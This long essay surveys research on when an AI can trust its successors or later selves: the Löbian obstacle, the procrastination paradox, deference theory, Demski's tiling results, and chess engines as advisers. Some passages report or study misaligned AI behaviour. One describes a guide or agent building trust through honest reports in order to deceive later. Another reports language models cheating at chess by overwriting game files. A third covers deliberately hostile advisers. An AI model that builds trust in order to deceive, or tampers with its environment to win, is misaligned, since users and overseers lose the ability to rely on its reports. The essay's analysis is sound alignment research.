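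Muehlhauser doubted that this was practical, since formal verification scales badly and takes a lot of human labour. Fallenstein expected future AIs to be able to do it, because they would not get bored by long chains of lemmas and their designers could give them intuitions about code that translate easily into proofs. She accepted that an AI, like a person, might rely on a method simply because it usually works when the task is one where it can recover from a mistake, such as image processing. She did not think it would do so for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

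Proofs can also fail from a shared cause. If the definition of a good outcome is mistaken, every proof in the chain could be valid and every successor still do the wrong thing. Hardware errors are easier to deal with. A proof shows how a program behaves on an ideal computer, and on a real one a cosmic ray can flip a bit, but Fallenstein would handle this with error correction and probabilistic reasoning. So a proof-based AI would face a tiny risk at each step if its definitions and proof checker are right, plus one larger risk that they are not. This is the structure Steinhardt described. His disagreement with Fallenstein is about whether anything short of proof could make the shared component dependable enough. She found it conceivable that a more human-like way of reasoning would be safe enough for a self-modifying AI, but thought researchers were unlikely to find one by accident.

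### Is a billion the right number?

Another commenter asked Yudkowsky why an AI should need billions of successive changes when people do without them. Yudkowsky replied that many gains may come from small modifications, and that ruling these out makes the AI less free to improve. The commenter answered that a safe AI needs good goals that stay fairly stable, and needn't be as free as possible. A deliberately limited AI might even work out how to keep a freer one's goals stable.

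Christiano's estimate of "tens" of changes affects the calculation far more than martingales do. Ten handovers have a 99 per cent chance of success if the risk of failure at each is about one in 1,000, and still have a 60 per cent chance if it is 5 per cent. Nobody can claim a risk of one in 100 billion for unaided human judgment about anything complicated, but careful people might reach one in 1,000 in some fields. That is still a demanding standard, and confirming it by observation would take thousands of comparable cases.

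Most of a billion edits would also leave the AI's way of judging later edits unchanged. An edit that speeds up a sorting routine can introduce a bug, but it does not put a new decision-maker in charge, so what matters is how often the AI changes the part of itself that approves edits. Fallenstein's own distinction between image processing and goal checking gives some support to this point. However, if the AI bundles a hundred million edits into one handover, the new agent will differ more from the old one than it would after a small edit, and the old agent will find it harder to judge.

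The risk need not be the same at each step either. If the first handover carries a risk of 0.5 per cent and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 1 per cent even if the chain never ends. There is some reason to expect the risk to decline, because each successor should be a better judge than its parent. But better judgement helps only if the successor has kept the goal. A successor that has lost it will pass on the wrong goal more reliably than its parent could have passed on the right one, so most of the danger lies in the first few handovers, which the least capable agents have to approve.

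Even a founder who makes only one handover has to think about the whole chain. In the exchange with Steinhardt, Fallenstein imagined AI number 1,000,000, built by AI number 999,999 on principles that neither the founder nor the first AI could understand. The founder can argue that this AI will be safe only on the grounds that AI number 999,999 makes only safe agents, because it was itself built by an agent that makes only safe agents, and so on back to the start of the chain. Two thought experiments show how an argument of this form can go wrong.

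### Passing the buck

Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) includes a parable in which you ask a young mathematician for the proof of a surprising theorem, and she tells you that she heard it from her thesis advisor. She has made sure that her advisor reasons in the same system as she does and never states a theorem without being certain of it. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and because their world has no beginning, the chain goes back forever. Everyone in the chain can argue that the theorem is true because a perfectly reliable predecessor established it, but nobody has ever proved it, so it could even be 0 = 1.

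Fallenstein used the parable to defend an apparent defect in Weaver's suggestion that an AI may act on "A is provable" just as it would on A. The suggestion covers any number of layers, so the AI may also act on "it is provable that A is provable". Such an AI can use a result from a separate theorem-proving machine only if the machine also displays the result's number of layers. This requirement prevents the mathematicians' mistake, though she and Yudkowsky at first saw it as a failure to trust a machine that reasons just as the AI does. A machine that takes a result from another machine showing 1,584 layers must itself show at least 1,585. The number falls with every step back along the chain, so the chain has to end at someone who did the proof. The proof system also does not get weaker from one link to the next, whereas it does when each agent can trust only a weaker successor.

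Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that the problem arises only in infinite worlds. She agreed that our world is probably finite, but standard mathematics can describe infinite ones, so a proof system that accepted the advisors' reasoning would be inconsistent. Circular trust also causes the same problem as an endless chain, even in a finite world. For example, two newspapers might each print a rumour because the other has printed it, without either checking whether it is true.

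An agent can even form such a circle by itself. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop in 2015, describes an agent that faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself act in the same situation. The agent knows that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could seemingly copy the action without checking it. A commenter objected that a perfect predictor could then tell the agent, "You are about to do this." The agent would infer that the action must be safe, since it takes only safe ones, and would do it, whatever the action was. The commenter wanted some version of the agent to have done the checking. The summary's author then added the condition that the copy must have reached its decision without imitating anyone.

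The second thought experiment, from *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), is about an agent whose goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then next time it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can safely wait. The same argument applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. They stress that it doesn't depend on how the agent works, as long as the agent has enough trust in its successor's reasoning.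 A system that Christiano and others had designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities had almost the same problem.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes the problem precise. If each theory in an infinite series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then every theory in the series has only "nonstandard" models. This means the theories can be true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a system, "the button gets pressed at some time n" can be true because n is one of the extra numbers, even if nobody presses the button at time 1, 2, 3 or any other ordinary number.

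Fallenstein and Soares see a benefit in the Löbian obstacle here. An agent that reasons in standard set theory cannot prove that its successor will get the button pressed. It therefore cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button itself. The obstacle blocks harmless self-modifications and harmful delay for the same reason, so anyone who removes it has to find another way to prevent the delay.

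Their partial solution uses the endless series of sound theories from Fallenstein's 2013 report. It works for goals about what has happened by each point in time, such as the AI not having destroyed the world by then. It also works for an agent that gives later rewards less and less weight, because the agent can compare plans over longer and longer finite periods and ignore a remainder that shrinks towards zero. It doesn't work for the agent with the button, which values an outcome equally however long it is delayed. According to the summary of the 2015 workshop, some designs by then avoided both the obstacle and the paradox, but with restrictions that left the participants dissatisfied. One design, for instance, trusted an exact copy of itself only for some of its goals.

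Fallenstein and Soares named the paradox after people who always plan to do a task "later". Most people eventually notice that they keep putting the task off, because they remember earlier delays, and each delay is evidence that tomorrow's self will not do it either. The agent in the paradox treats each moment as if it were the first. Trust that is revised with experience is therefore less exposed to the paradox than trust based only on similar reasoning, provided that there are failures to observe and time left to act on them.

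### Checking at intervals

In the discussion of *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a commenter objected that real people don't behave like the advisors. People have less than full confidence in a second-hand claim, and their confidence falls with each further link until somebody needs the claim badly enough to check it. A community could make these checks regular if members supplied proofs on request and someone asked for one roughly every so many steps. Those who received a proof would become authorities for the others. The commenter thought people already do more or less this, so anyone who claims it cannot work has a lot to explain.

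Periodic checking works for theorems. If each link is 99 per cent reliable and someone checks the proof after every twenty links, each check brings confidence back up, and it never drops below about 82 per cent, however long the chain becomes.

A chain of successors is harder to check in this way than a chain of mathematicians. Following a proof takes much less ability than finding one, so a weaker mathematician can often check a stronger one's work, but nobody knows a comparably easy way to verify that a smarter agent has kept its predecessor's goals. The checker also needs enough power to correct the errors it finds. A mathematician can withdraw a flawed theorem, but a founder who discovers a problem after twenty generations may no longer be able to change anything. Periodic checks could lower the reliability required at each handover to a level people can achieve, but only while the earlier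 agent can still understand what it finds and reverse the decision.

### Proofs for every change

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026), a recent paper on program verification, applies the idea of a check at every step to programs that can inspect and alter themselves while running. Programmers have long distrusted such programs because they are hard to reason about. Amin separates three components: the system being changed, a "gate" that accepts or rejects changes, and a proposer that suggests them. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model. Nobody has to trust it, because it must submit evidence with each change and the gate checks that evidence. In her main example, the evidence is a formal proof, and the small core of the proof assistant Lean verifies it.

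The example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level determines how the level below behaves. A program can propose a change to how the level above it applies functions. The gate admits a change only with a proof that it is a "conservative extension", meaning that it adds new behaviour without altering existing behaviour. One admitted change makes a number in the function position multiply its arguments, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

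The system remains a conservative extension of the one it started from, however many changes the gate admits. The risk doesn't grow with the number of steps, even if the proposer is much cleverer than the gate, because the risk lies in the Lean core and in the choice of what to prove. This is a working example of one dependable component protecting a long chain. It also avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, since the system never has to prove its own checker sound. The gate's rules can change too, but only through the gate one level up.

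The guarantee is narrower than what a founder would want from a successor. It covers what certain expressions evaluate to, with no reference to the outside world, and under this rule the system could never correct a mistake in its original behaviour. The gate also checks every change, which doesn't amount to endorsing the proposer, whereas a parent that hands over its place must let the successor act on its own decisions. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated self-modification as an open question.

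*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". People trust it if they assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

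The proof adapts Gödel's. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always halt. Build a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from what P returns. In every other case G stops at once. If A is accurate, G always halts, since it runs P only when A has correctly judged that P always halts. But A can never reach that verdict about G. If it did, running G on itself and the record of that verdict would require G to return something different from what G returns. So an accurate A has to return "don't know", while anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G halts. Extending A to handle G doesn't help, because the same construction yields a new G for the extended system.

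If a parent takes the place of the humans, the theorem implies that an accurate successor which the parent trusts completely cannot match the parent on every problem. This loss may not matter much in practice. The proof shows a failure only on unusual programs that refer back to the system judging them, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could still solve very many interesting problems, and that looser definitions of the three properties might be compatible. However, they also prove a version for systems that check whether programs enter "harmful" states, as long as the checking system always finishes and does not enter such states itself. The theorem gives no reason to think that trusting an accurate system is a mistake, and the people can solve the problem only because they trust it.

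Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the demand for perfect accuracy. They consider a randomised system that always finishes. If it ever answers "halts" for a program, it must do so with a frequency within 0.25 of the program's real chance of halting, and a matching rule applies to "does not halt". For any such system, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but about which the system only ever says "don't know". In both versions, though, the people who trust the system assume outright that it meets the standard. Someone who is only 95 per cent sure that A is accurate has good reason to expect that G halts, but no proof.

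## Trust as deference under uncertainty

A patient who is 95 per cent sure that her surgeon is competent treats his judgment as evidence. She can't prove that he is competent, but she isn't trusting him blindly, because she thinks she will probably do better by relying on his judgment than on her own. On this third view of human trust, endorsing a more capable agent is an ordinary decision under uncertainty. Christiano took much the same view when he advised agents to treat their own judgment like the opinions of wise peers. He admitted, though, that it was unclear what an agent knows once it has learned that a source is trustworthy. Philosophers who study expert opinion have an exact answer to that question.

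### Power of attorney

The simplest rule for deferring to an expert, which philosophers call Reflection, is to adopt whatever opinions she turns out to hold. The rule fails when the expert doubts herself, as good experts often do. Suppose she is only 70 per cent sure that her opinions are the ones to follow. On the supposition that they are, you must be certain of it. But Reflection requires you to adopt all her opinions on that supposition, including her 70 per cent confidence, so you cannot follow it. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such an expert modest and look for a rule that allows people to defer to her.

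A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. This rule is too permissive. Dorst and colleagues construct an "expert" who, faced with two hypotheses, always gives the true one a probability of only 20 per cent. If you and he both learned that his opinions were the expert's, you could each work out which hypothesis was true. You would then agree, which is all the repaired rule requires. But if you let him choose your side in an even bet, you would lose every time.

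Their own proposal defines deference in terms of decisions. You defer to an expert if, for every decision, you would be at least as happy to let her opinions settle it as to settle it yourself. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney, the legal authority to act on another person's behalf. But the expert contributes only her probabilities, which are combined with your values to choose the option that does best on average.

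### Total trust

Nobody can run through every possible decision to check whether an expert passes this test. Dorst and colleagues therefore looked for an equivalent condition on opinions alone, and they call the one they found total trust. Take any quantity X whose value you don't know, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the profit from a plan, and any number t. If you learn that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, then your own estimate, given that fact, must be at least t too:

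E_you(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Here, an estimate of X is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of a statement is a special case, because it equals the estimate of a quantity that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false.

Total trust requires that when you learn which side of a threshold the expert's estimate is on, your own estimate ends up on the same side. The two estimates don't have to match. This allows for modest experts, who are unsure what their own estimates are. A modest expert may not know that her estimate is high, but learning this would normally raise it, so it would stay above the threshold.

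The main theorem states that you totally trust an expert if and only if you would give her power of attorney over every decision. To prove one direction, suppose total trust fails because you expect X to be only 95 given that she estimates it at 100 or more. Now suppose she chooses for you between X and a fixed payment just under 100. She will take X whenever her estimate is 100 or more, and in those cases you expect to lose nearly 5, so you would rather take the payment yourself than let her choose.

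For the other half, suppose total trust holds and the expert must choose between two options. She picks the first if she estimates that its value minus the second's is at least zero. Given that she does, total trust requires your own estimate of the difference to be at least zero too, so you have no objection to her choice. The same reasoning applies when she picks the second option. The proof is harder with three or more options.

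The condition has to cover quantities as well as probabilities. Dorst had earlier conjectured that it was enough to follow the expert's probabilities in this way, including conditional ones, but a computer search found a counterexample. It has three possible states of the world, to which the trustor assigns probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent, and a bet that pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert might hold any of three sets of opinions, all of which favour the bet, so the trustor knows that the expert will accept it. The trustor satisfies Dorst's earlier condition, but by her own probabilities the bet loses 0.26 on average, so she would rather decline it.

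Totally trusting an expert is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if someone who wants a good score does best by reporting her real estimates.

People seldom trust anyone this much on every subject. *Local Trust*, an essay that explains the paper's ideas to a wider audience, applies the condition to one subject at a time. You can let the weather service decide whether you take an umbrella and ignore its views on share prices. The essay's forecaster, Alice, always gives rain a chance of 0, 25, 75 or 100 per cent. When she says 75 per cent, you think the real chance is 70, so you don't adopt her opinion. But suppose she is at least 75 per cent confident on 60 days. She says 75 per cent on 50 of them, and it rains on 35. She says 100 per cent on the other ten, and it rains on all of them. It then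 rains on 45 of the 60 days, exactly 75 per cent, so total trust holds at that threshold.

You would therefore rather let Alice bet for you than bet on the opinion you held before hearing her forecast. You would do even better to hear her forecast and correct it yourself. So people can totally trust an expert and still have something to add to her forecast.

### A guide with other values

Suppose a haulier must decide whether to drive a lorry across a frozen lake. Crossing gains her £10,000 if the ice is safe and costs her £90,000 if it breaks, while staying put gains her nothing. She thinks the ice is safe with probability 0.8. Crossing is then worth 0.8 × £10,000 − 0.2 × £90,000 = −£10,000 on average, so she would stay. Crossing would be worthwhile only if she were more than 90 per cent sure that the ice was safe.

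A local guide can inspect the ice and then decide for her. She expects that after inspecting it, he will put the probability of safety at either 0.98 or 0.62, with equal chance, and she would accept either figure as her own. She can therefore work out how much it is worth to let him choose, even though she does not yet know what he will choose.

| Guide's probability that the ice is safe | Value of crossing to the haulier | Result if the guide shares her values | Result if he counts the loss as 10 |
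|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | +8 | crosses: +8 | crosses: +8 |
| 0.62 | −28 | stays: 0 | crosses: −28 |
| Average | −10 | +4 | −10 |

For a person choosing whether to defer to a guide who shares her values, deferring is worth +4 and deciding herself is worth 0. Deferring to him is the kind of endorsement Vinge's principle requires, because it depends on how his opinions relate to the truth rather than on predicting what he will choose.

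The guide in the last column has the same beliefs, and the haulier totally trusts them. But this guide counts a lost lorry as a loss of only 10, perhaps because it isn't his, so he crosses whenever he thinks the ice is more likely safe than not. That leads him to cross in both cases, so deferring to him is worth −10, no better than crossing without an inspection. The theorem still holds, because it concerns decisions that combine the expert's probabilities with the trustor's values. Trusting someone's beliefs, however good they are, is not enough reason to trust his choices. The guide's values need not match the haulier's exactly, since a guide who put the loss anywhere between 17 and 490 would make the choices the haulier wants.

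She could instead ask the second guide for his probability and decide herself, which would again be worth +4 if he answered honestly. But a guide who wants to cross has a reason to say 0.98 whatever he finds. And a founder that hands its place to a successor would lose most of the benefit of doing so if it had to ask for a probability before each decision.

Shared values don't help if the guide is badly overconfident. Suppose the ice is safe 88 per cent of the time when he says 98 per cent, and 72 per cent of the time when he says 62. The haulier's overall probability that the ice is safe is still 0.8. But crossing when he says 98 is now worth 8.8 − 10.8 = −2, so deferring is worth −1 and she should make the decision herself.

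### What the theorem takes for granted

Total trust measures the expert against the trustor, not against an absolute standard. Even when the good guide approves a crossing, the haulier loses the lorry one time in fifty, so the chance that the ice holds for 34 such crossings in a row is about one half. The haulier may accept that risk if she can buy another lorry. But a founder can totally trust a successor that will probably ruin everything, if the founder expects its own judgment to be even worse. Fallenstein's worry about long chains of handovers therefore still applies. The founder can use the theory of deference to weigh the risk, and may conclude that it should build nothing.

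The theorem also assumes that the trustor and the expert both assign precise probabilities to the same finite list of possible states of the world. That is reasonable when the expert is a guide on a lake. But a much smarter successor may consider possibilities that its parent has no concepts for, in which case the parent has no estimate of its own to compare with the successor's.

The options must also be fixed, so that they don't change with the expert's opinion. Suppose Alice buys tickets that pay £1 if it rains, from a seller who has already heard her forecast. When she says 75 per cent, he can charge her 75p for a ticket that you think is worth 70p. Dorst and colleagues discuss such losses, which can arise even when the trustor would give the expert power of attorney over any fixed set of options. They doubt that these losses show anyone to be irrational, because a ticket at a different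 price is a different option. Still, a founder has to consider them if its successor will deal with rivals who can read the successor's opinions and adjust their offers.

Finally, total trust describes what the trustor believes. When a reader of *Local Trust* asked whether the trustor has to know more about Alice's reliability than Alice does, the reply was that only the trustor's reaction to the forecasts matters, whether or not Alice is reliable. A fraud can produce such a belief, just as it can produce a preference not to modify an agent. The haulier can learn from the theorem what her belief commits her to, but she has to get the belief from somewhere else.

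### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over

The haulier and her guide form opinions about ice, but an agent that wants to trust its own later reasoning has to form opinions about its own opinions. This self-reference caused the proof-based agent to fail. Demski and colleagues start from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities.

A probabilistic version of the theorem would replace "I can prove φ" with "I give φ a probability of at least 1 − a", where a is small. Löb's argument uses the fact that a system which proves φ can also prove that φ is provable. The matching claim would be that an agent which gives φ at least 99 per cent is practically certain that it does. But an agent that knew its own probabilities this exactly would run into contradictions over sentences that refer to those probabilities. An agent can consistently be practically certain that it gives φ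 at least 98.9 per cent, or 98.999, or any other figure below 99. Löb's argument requires the full 99 per cent, so it doesn't work for probabilities.

A counterexample shows that no other argument could reach the same conclusion. Take the statement 0 = 1. The agent can disprove it, and it knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, so it knows that it gives 0 = 1 less than 90 per cent. "I give 0 = 1 at least 90 per cent" is therefore false, and a false statement implies anything, so the agent can prove "if I give 0 = 1 at least 90 per cent, then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent could then prove that 0 = 1. A proof system can't begin this argument, because it would first have to prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, which would mean proving its own consistency.

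All this assumes that some agent can have consistent probabilities about its own probabilities. Christiano and others described a way of assigning them in 2013, but no real computer could carry it out.

### Leaving a later self alone

Demski and colleagues try to supply the missing positive result. They ask whether an agent that maximises expected utility would ever want to fix one of its later choices in advance, and many agents would. For example, a country that has threatened to retaliate against an attack may see no point in retaliating once attacked, so it would like to bind itself beforehand. The paper therefore uses updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew what situation it would face, so in principle it does not need commitments.

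Every version of the result has to assume fairness, meaning that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Otherwise, an agent could get a worse outcome just for leaving itself unmodified.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole policy, its response to every situation, in a single calculation. Any policy that includes a self-modification leads to the same outward behaviour as some policy without one, so under fairness the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. But this agent has chosen every response in advance, so the result does not satisfy Vinge's principle.

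A more realistic agent chooses each response separately, and it can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button, forgets which one, and presses again, knowing that this is the second time. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it pressed green before, red looks better, and it may end up with $5 when it could have had $10. An agent that expects such failures has good reason to restrict its own later choices.

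The paper's second theorem rules out these traps by assuming that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as the one it would take itself. Given this assumption and fairness, no self-modification looks better to the agent than staying unchanged. Demski and colleagues do not accept this as an explanation of self-trust, because it rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

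Their third theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. Each self-modification may fix only one later response and may not set off further modifications. Suppose the agent is considering on Monday whether to fix what it will do on Friday. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. By fairness, fixing Friday's response is worth the same as leaving itself unmodified and giving that response on Friday anyway.
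2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday action and a Friday response.
3. The agent expects at least as much from "on Friday I will do whatever belongs to the best combination" as from that combination spelled out.
4. The Friday response that belongs to the best combination is also the one that will look best when the agent considers Friday alone.
5. The agent knows that on Friday it will choose whatever looks best. So leaving Friday open is worth at least as much as fixing it.

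The agent only has to know the rule it will use to choose on Friday, not what it will do. In this respect, the theorem satisfies Vinge's principle.

### Explaining trust or presupposing it

The argument relies mostly on the third line, which Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value). They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Suppose a player can see that a particular move would give her a 70 per cent chance of winning. The assumption requires her to assign a probability of at least 70 per cent to "I will win by playing whatever my own calculations pick". If she assigns only 66 per cent because she sometimes miscalculates, she would do better to commit to that move now. Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption almost violates Vinge's principle, since the agent needn't know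 its future actions but must judge their quality as well as if it did.

So the theorem shows that an agent with enough confidence in its later choices has no reason to restrict them. It assumes that confidence, much as the theorem about total trust assumes the trustor's opinion of the expert. It still improves on assuming outright that one's decisions are good, because it separates the parts of self-trust. The player who says 66 trusts her motives, knows her method, and doubts only her arithmetic. A designer who knew this would try to improve her arithmetic and leave her goals alone.

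The theorem applies less to smarter successors than to an agent's later selves. The modifications it covers fix single responses, and none of them makes the agent more capable. Monday's agent and Friday's also share the same probabilities and values, so the theorem doesn't cover a guide who doesn't care about the lorry. Finally, it shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so.

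### Learning to trust

People usually learn how good their decisions tend to be, rather than assuming that their later decisions will be good. Some of the work that followed the 2025 paper tries to give artificial agents the same basis for trust.

Abram Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* of January 2026 describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. The first paper treated self-modifications as a separate kind of action and assumed that they always work. The second gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is closer to the situation of a person who might later be drunk or tired. Demski considers it an incremental improvement.

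*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned note that has not been peer reviewed, addresses the third line directly. It lets the agent underestimate its later choice by some amount ε, and shows that the appeal of self-modification then grows by at most ε. The chess player who says 66 instead of 70 would give up at most four percentage points to fix her move. The note then considers an agent that repeatedly makes similar choices, observes the rewards, and corrects its estimates. Under certain conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero, and the average advantage of self-modification shrinks with it.

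An agent's average error can shrink to zero even if it never stops making errors. If the agent misjudged itself on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 100 errors in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million. The average would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but that doesn't protect a founder that could be ruined by one bad handover. The note also relies on assumptions about the agent's situation, for instance that its choice in one situation gives it no information about its choice in another. Without these assumptions, the agent has to explore to be sure of finding the best policy, and an agent that explores possible successors will sometimes build a bad one.

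Demski and colleagues noted that an agent cannot learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences. They therefore expect that realistic theorems will always have to restrict self-modification in some way.

Limited computing power causes a further problem for updateless agents. Such an agent follows the commitments it would have made at the start, when its beliefs are least reliable because it has had the least time to think. Demski and colleagues hope to build on logical induction, a framework for agents whose beliefs about mathematics improve with thought and avoid easily exploited inconsistencies. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of his research plans, Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents of this kind, which he hopes to improve significantly.

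Demski has also turned to trust between different agents. According to *Abram Demski*, a page about his work from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he wants to know when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another. Observation may not settle this because, according to another version of the MATS page, intelligent agents can break patterns that have otherwise held reliably. Unlike ice, a guide knows that someone is keeping records of him, and he can report honestly on forty crossings so that the haulier will believe a false report on the forty-first.

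## Chess engines and other advisers stronger than their users

A chess player who consults an engine, a program that assesses positions and picks moves, does not have to worry that it is giving her good suggestions now so that she will trust a ruinous one later. She also knows the engine's goal and can look up how much better it plays than she does. People rely on many things that outperform them, but they can rarely measure the difference in ability so exactly.

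### Forecasting the score without the moves

Chess players compare their strength by Elo ratings, which come from the results of past games. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Only the difference between the ratings matters. Regan (2015), in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, puts a club novice at about 1200, an International Master at about 2400 and the world champion of the time, Magnus Carlsen, at 2850. Engines running on ordinary desktop computers had by then reached 3200 on every rating list.

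| Opponent of an engine rated 3200 | Rating gap | Engine's expected score per game |
|---|---|---|
| World champion (2850) | 350 | 0.88 |
| International Master (2400) | 800 | 0.99 |
| Club novice (1200) | 2000 | 0.99999 |

An International Master can therefore expect to score about one point in a hundred games, perhaps by drawing two of them. The figures are rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but few people doubt that the engine would win. According to *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, a 2024 forum post, by 2016 no human had won a game against a top engine in almost a decade.

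The same master would be bad at predicting the engine's moves. Suppose she guesses each move correctly with probability one half, independently of the others. Her chance of predicting all its moves in a 40-move game is then (½)⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Even if she guessed nine moves in ten, her chance would be only 1.5 per cent. Yet if she predicts before the game that the engine will win, she will almost always be right.

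Regan's work on cheating depends on this gap between predicting moves and predicting results. A player whose moves closely resemble an engine's may have had secret help, but the resemblance would be poor evidence if strong humans could regularly work out an engine's moves on their own.

The player who chose moves at random was just as unpredictable as Deep Blue, so the master's confidence must come from something else. Deep Blue's programmers could point to how their program searched, but users of later engines have often known less about how they work. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) recall that people wrote the criteria older programs used to judge a position, such as a knight being worth three pawns. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, received only the rules and developed its own criteria by playing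 itself. It then played a hundred games against Stockfish, the strongest engine at the time, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Its score of 0.64 corresponds to a gap of 100 Elo points. Strong players began to copy its style, apparently including its habit of pushing the pawns at the edge of the board, although nobody had told AlphaZero why such moves were good.

Chess also limits how far an engine can get ahead of its users. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) estimates that perfect play would rate below 3500, about 650 points above Carlsen. Regan measures skill in steps of 200 points, each of which gives the stronger player a score of about 75 per cent. There are eleven such steps between an adult beginner and a champion but, by these figures, little more than three between the champion and perfect play. Chess therefore shows people trusting an agent whose lead over the best human is smaller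 than the gap between that human and a beginner, whereas there is no known limit to how far a successor that runs a company or a war could surpass people.

### What the trust rests on

The rules of chess define winning. This goal is public and stays the same from one version of an engine to the next, and the user and the engine's designers can't disagree about whether the engine has reached it. The rules also determine which moves are legal, so an engine cannot win by doing something nobody had considered allowing.

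People have played hundreds of millions of games online, and engines can play thousands more against each other overnight. Regan points out that a hundred rated games in a year is a lot for a human, whereas a good election poll commonly needs 1,200 people. By that standard, the evidence about an engine is far better than the evidence about a grandmaster. It also arrives quickly, since a game takes hours at most, and a player who follows bad advice loses only a game and can play again.

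These conditions have made engines so dependable that researchers use them to grade human play. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) estimate players' strength from the quality of their moves instead of their results, and use a deeply searching engine's evaluations as a "relatively omniscient" guide to that quality. In his lecture slides, Regan jokes that it is "awful" that computers play much better than the best humans, then calls it "great" because they can produce huge amounts of authoritative analysis.

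Most decisions people hand to others lack several of these features, and even chess can lack one. Its rules are closed only if the player can access nothing but the board. Fortune (2025) describes an experiment by the research group Palisade in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, played against Stockfish and entered their moves through a computer's command line. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, both early reasoning models, were quick to cheat, and some models overwrote the game's files or used Stockfish to choose their moves.

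### From opponent to adviser

The master who predicts that the engine will beat her only has to believe that it plays well, so her prediction isn't an endorsement. When she takes its advice, she relies on it to guide her own game, and its strength is only part of what matters to her.

A chess engine's assessment of a position assumes that someone as strong as the engine will play the rest of the game. Suppose it advises a player to make a sacrifice that wins by force if she then finds five difficult moves, and she has an 80 per cent chance of finding each one. Her chance of finding all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If missing any of them loses the game, she would do better with a quiet move that gives her a 60 per cent chance of winning. The engine's assessment is correct, but its advice is good for her only if she keeps consulting it on the moves that follow.

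An adviser's usefulness also depends on how well it understands the opponent. Miller and colleagues imagine a perfect adviser that knows whether flawless play from any position leads to a win, a draw or a loss. They guess that a player with its help might beat a world-class human only 99 per cent of the time, though the figure could as well be 90 or 99.9. Many positions are theoretically drawn, and this adviser has no basis for choosing among them. But a grandmaster will often go wrong in some drawn positions and never in others, so an adviser that also understands human weaknesses can do better.

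Someone who lets the engine play the whole game avoids the problem of the sacrifice, because the engine makes the five difficult moves itself. A founder that hands its place to a successor avoids the same problem, but it can no longer reject a particular decision.

### Advisers who may be lying

Miller and colleagues propose building chess engines that, unlike commercial ones, are designed to make their users lose. A player would be randomly assigned either one of these or an adviser designed to help her win, and would know only the odds of each. The chance of a harmful adviser would be high enough that she would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it. To test whether the advice makes any difference, the experimenters could have her choose a move before hearing it, then let her only keep that move or switch to one the adviser suggested.

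The hostile adviser has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. If the player sees through one in time, she will stop listening. If it gives good advice for too long to win her trust, she may reach a position so strong that she no longer needs help. The best moves sometimes look bizarre to humans, so the friendly adviser may have to suggest weaker moves that the player will believe in. It also can't prove its good intentions by what it says, since the hostile adviser can say the same things.

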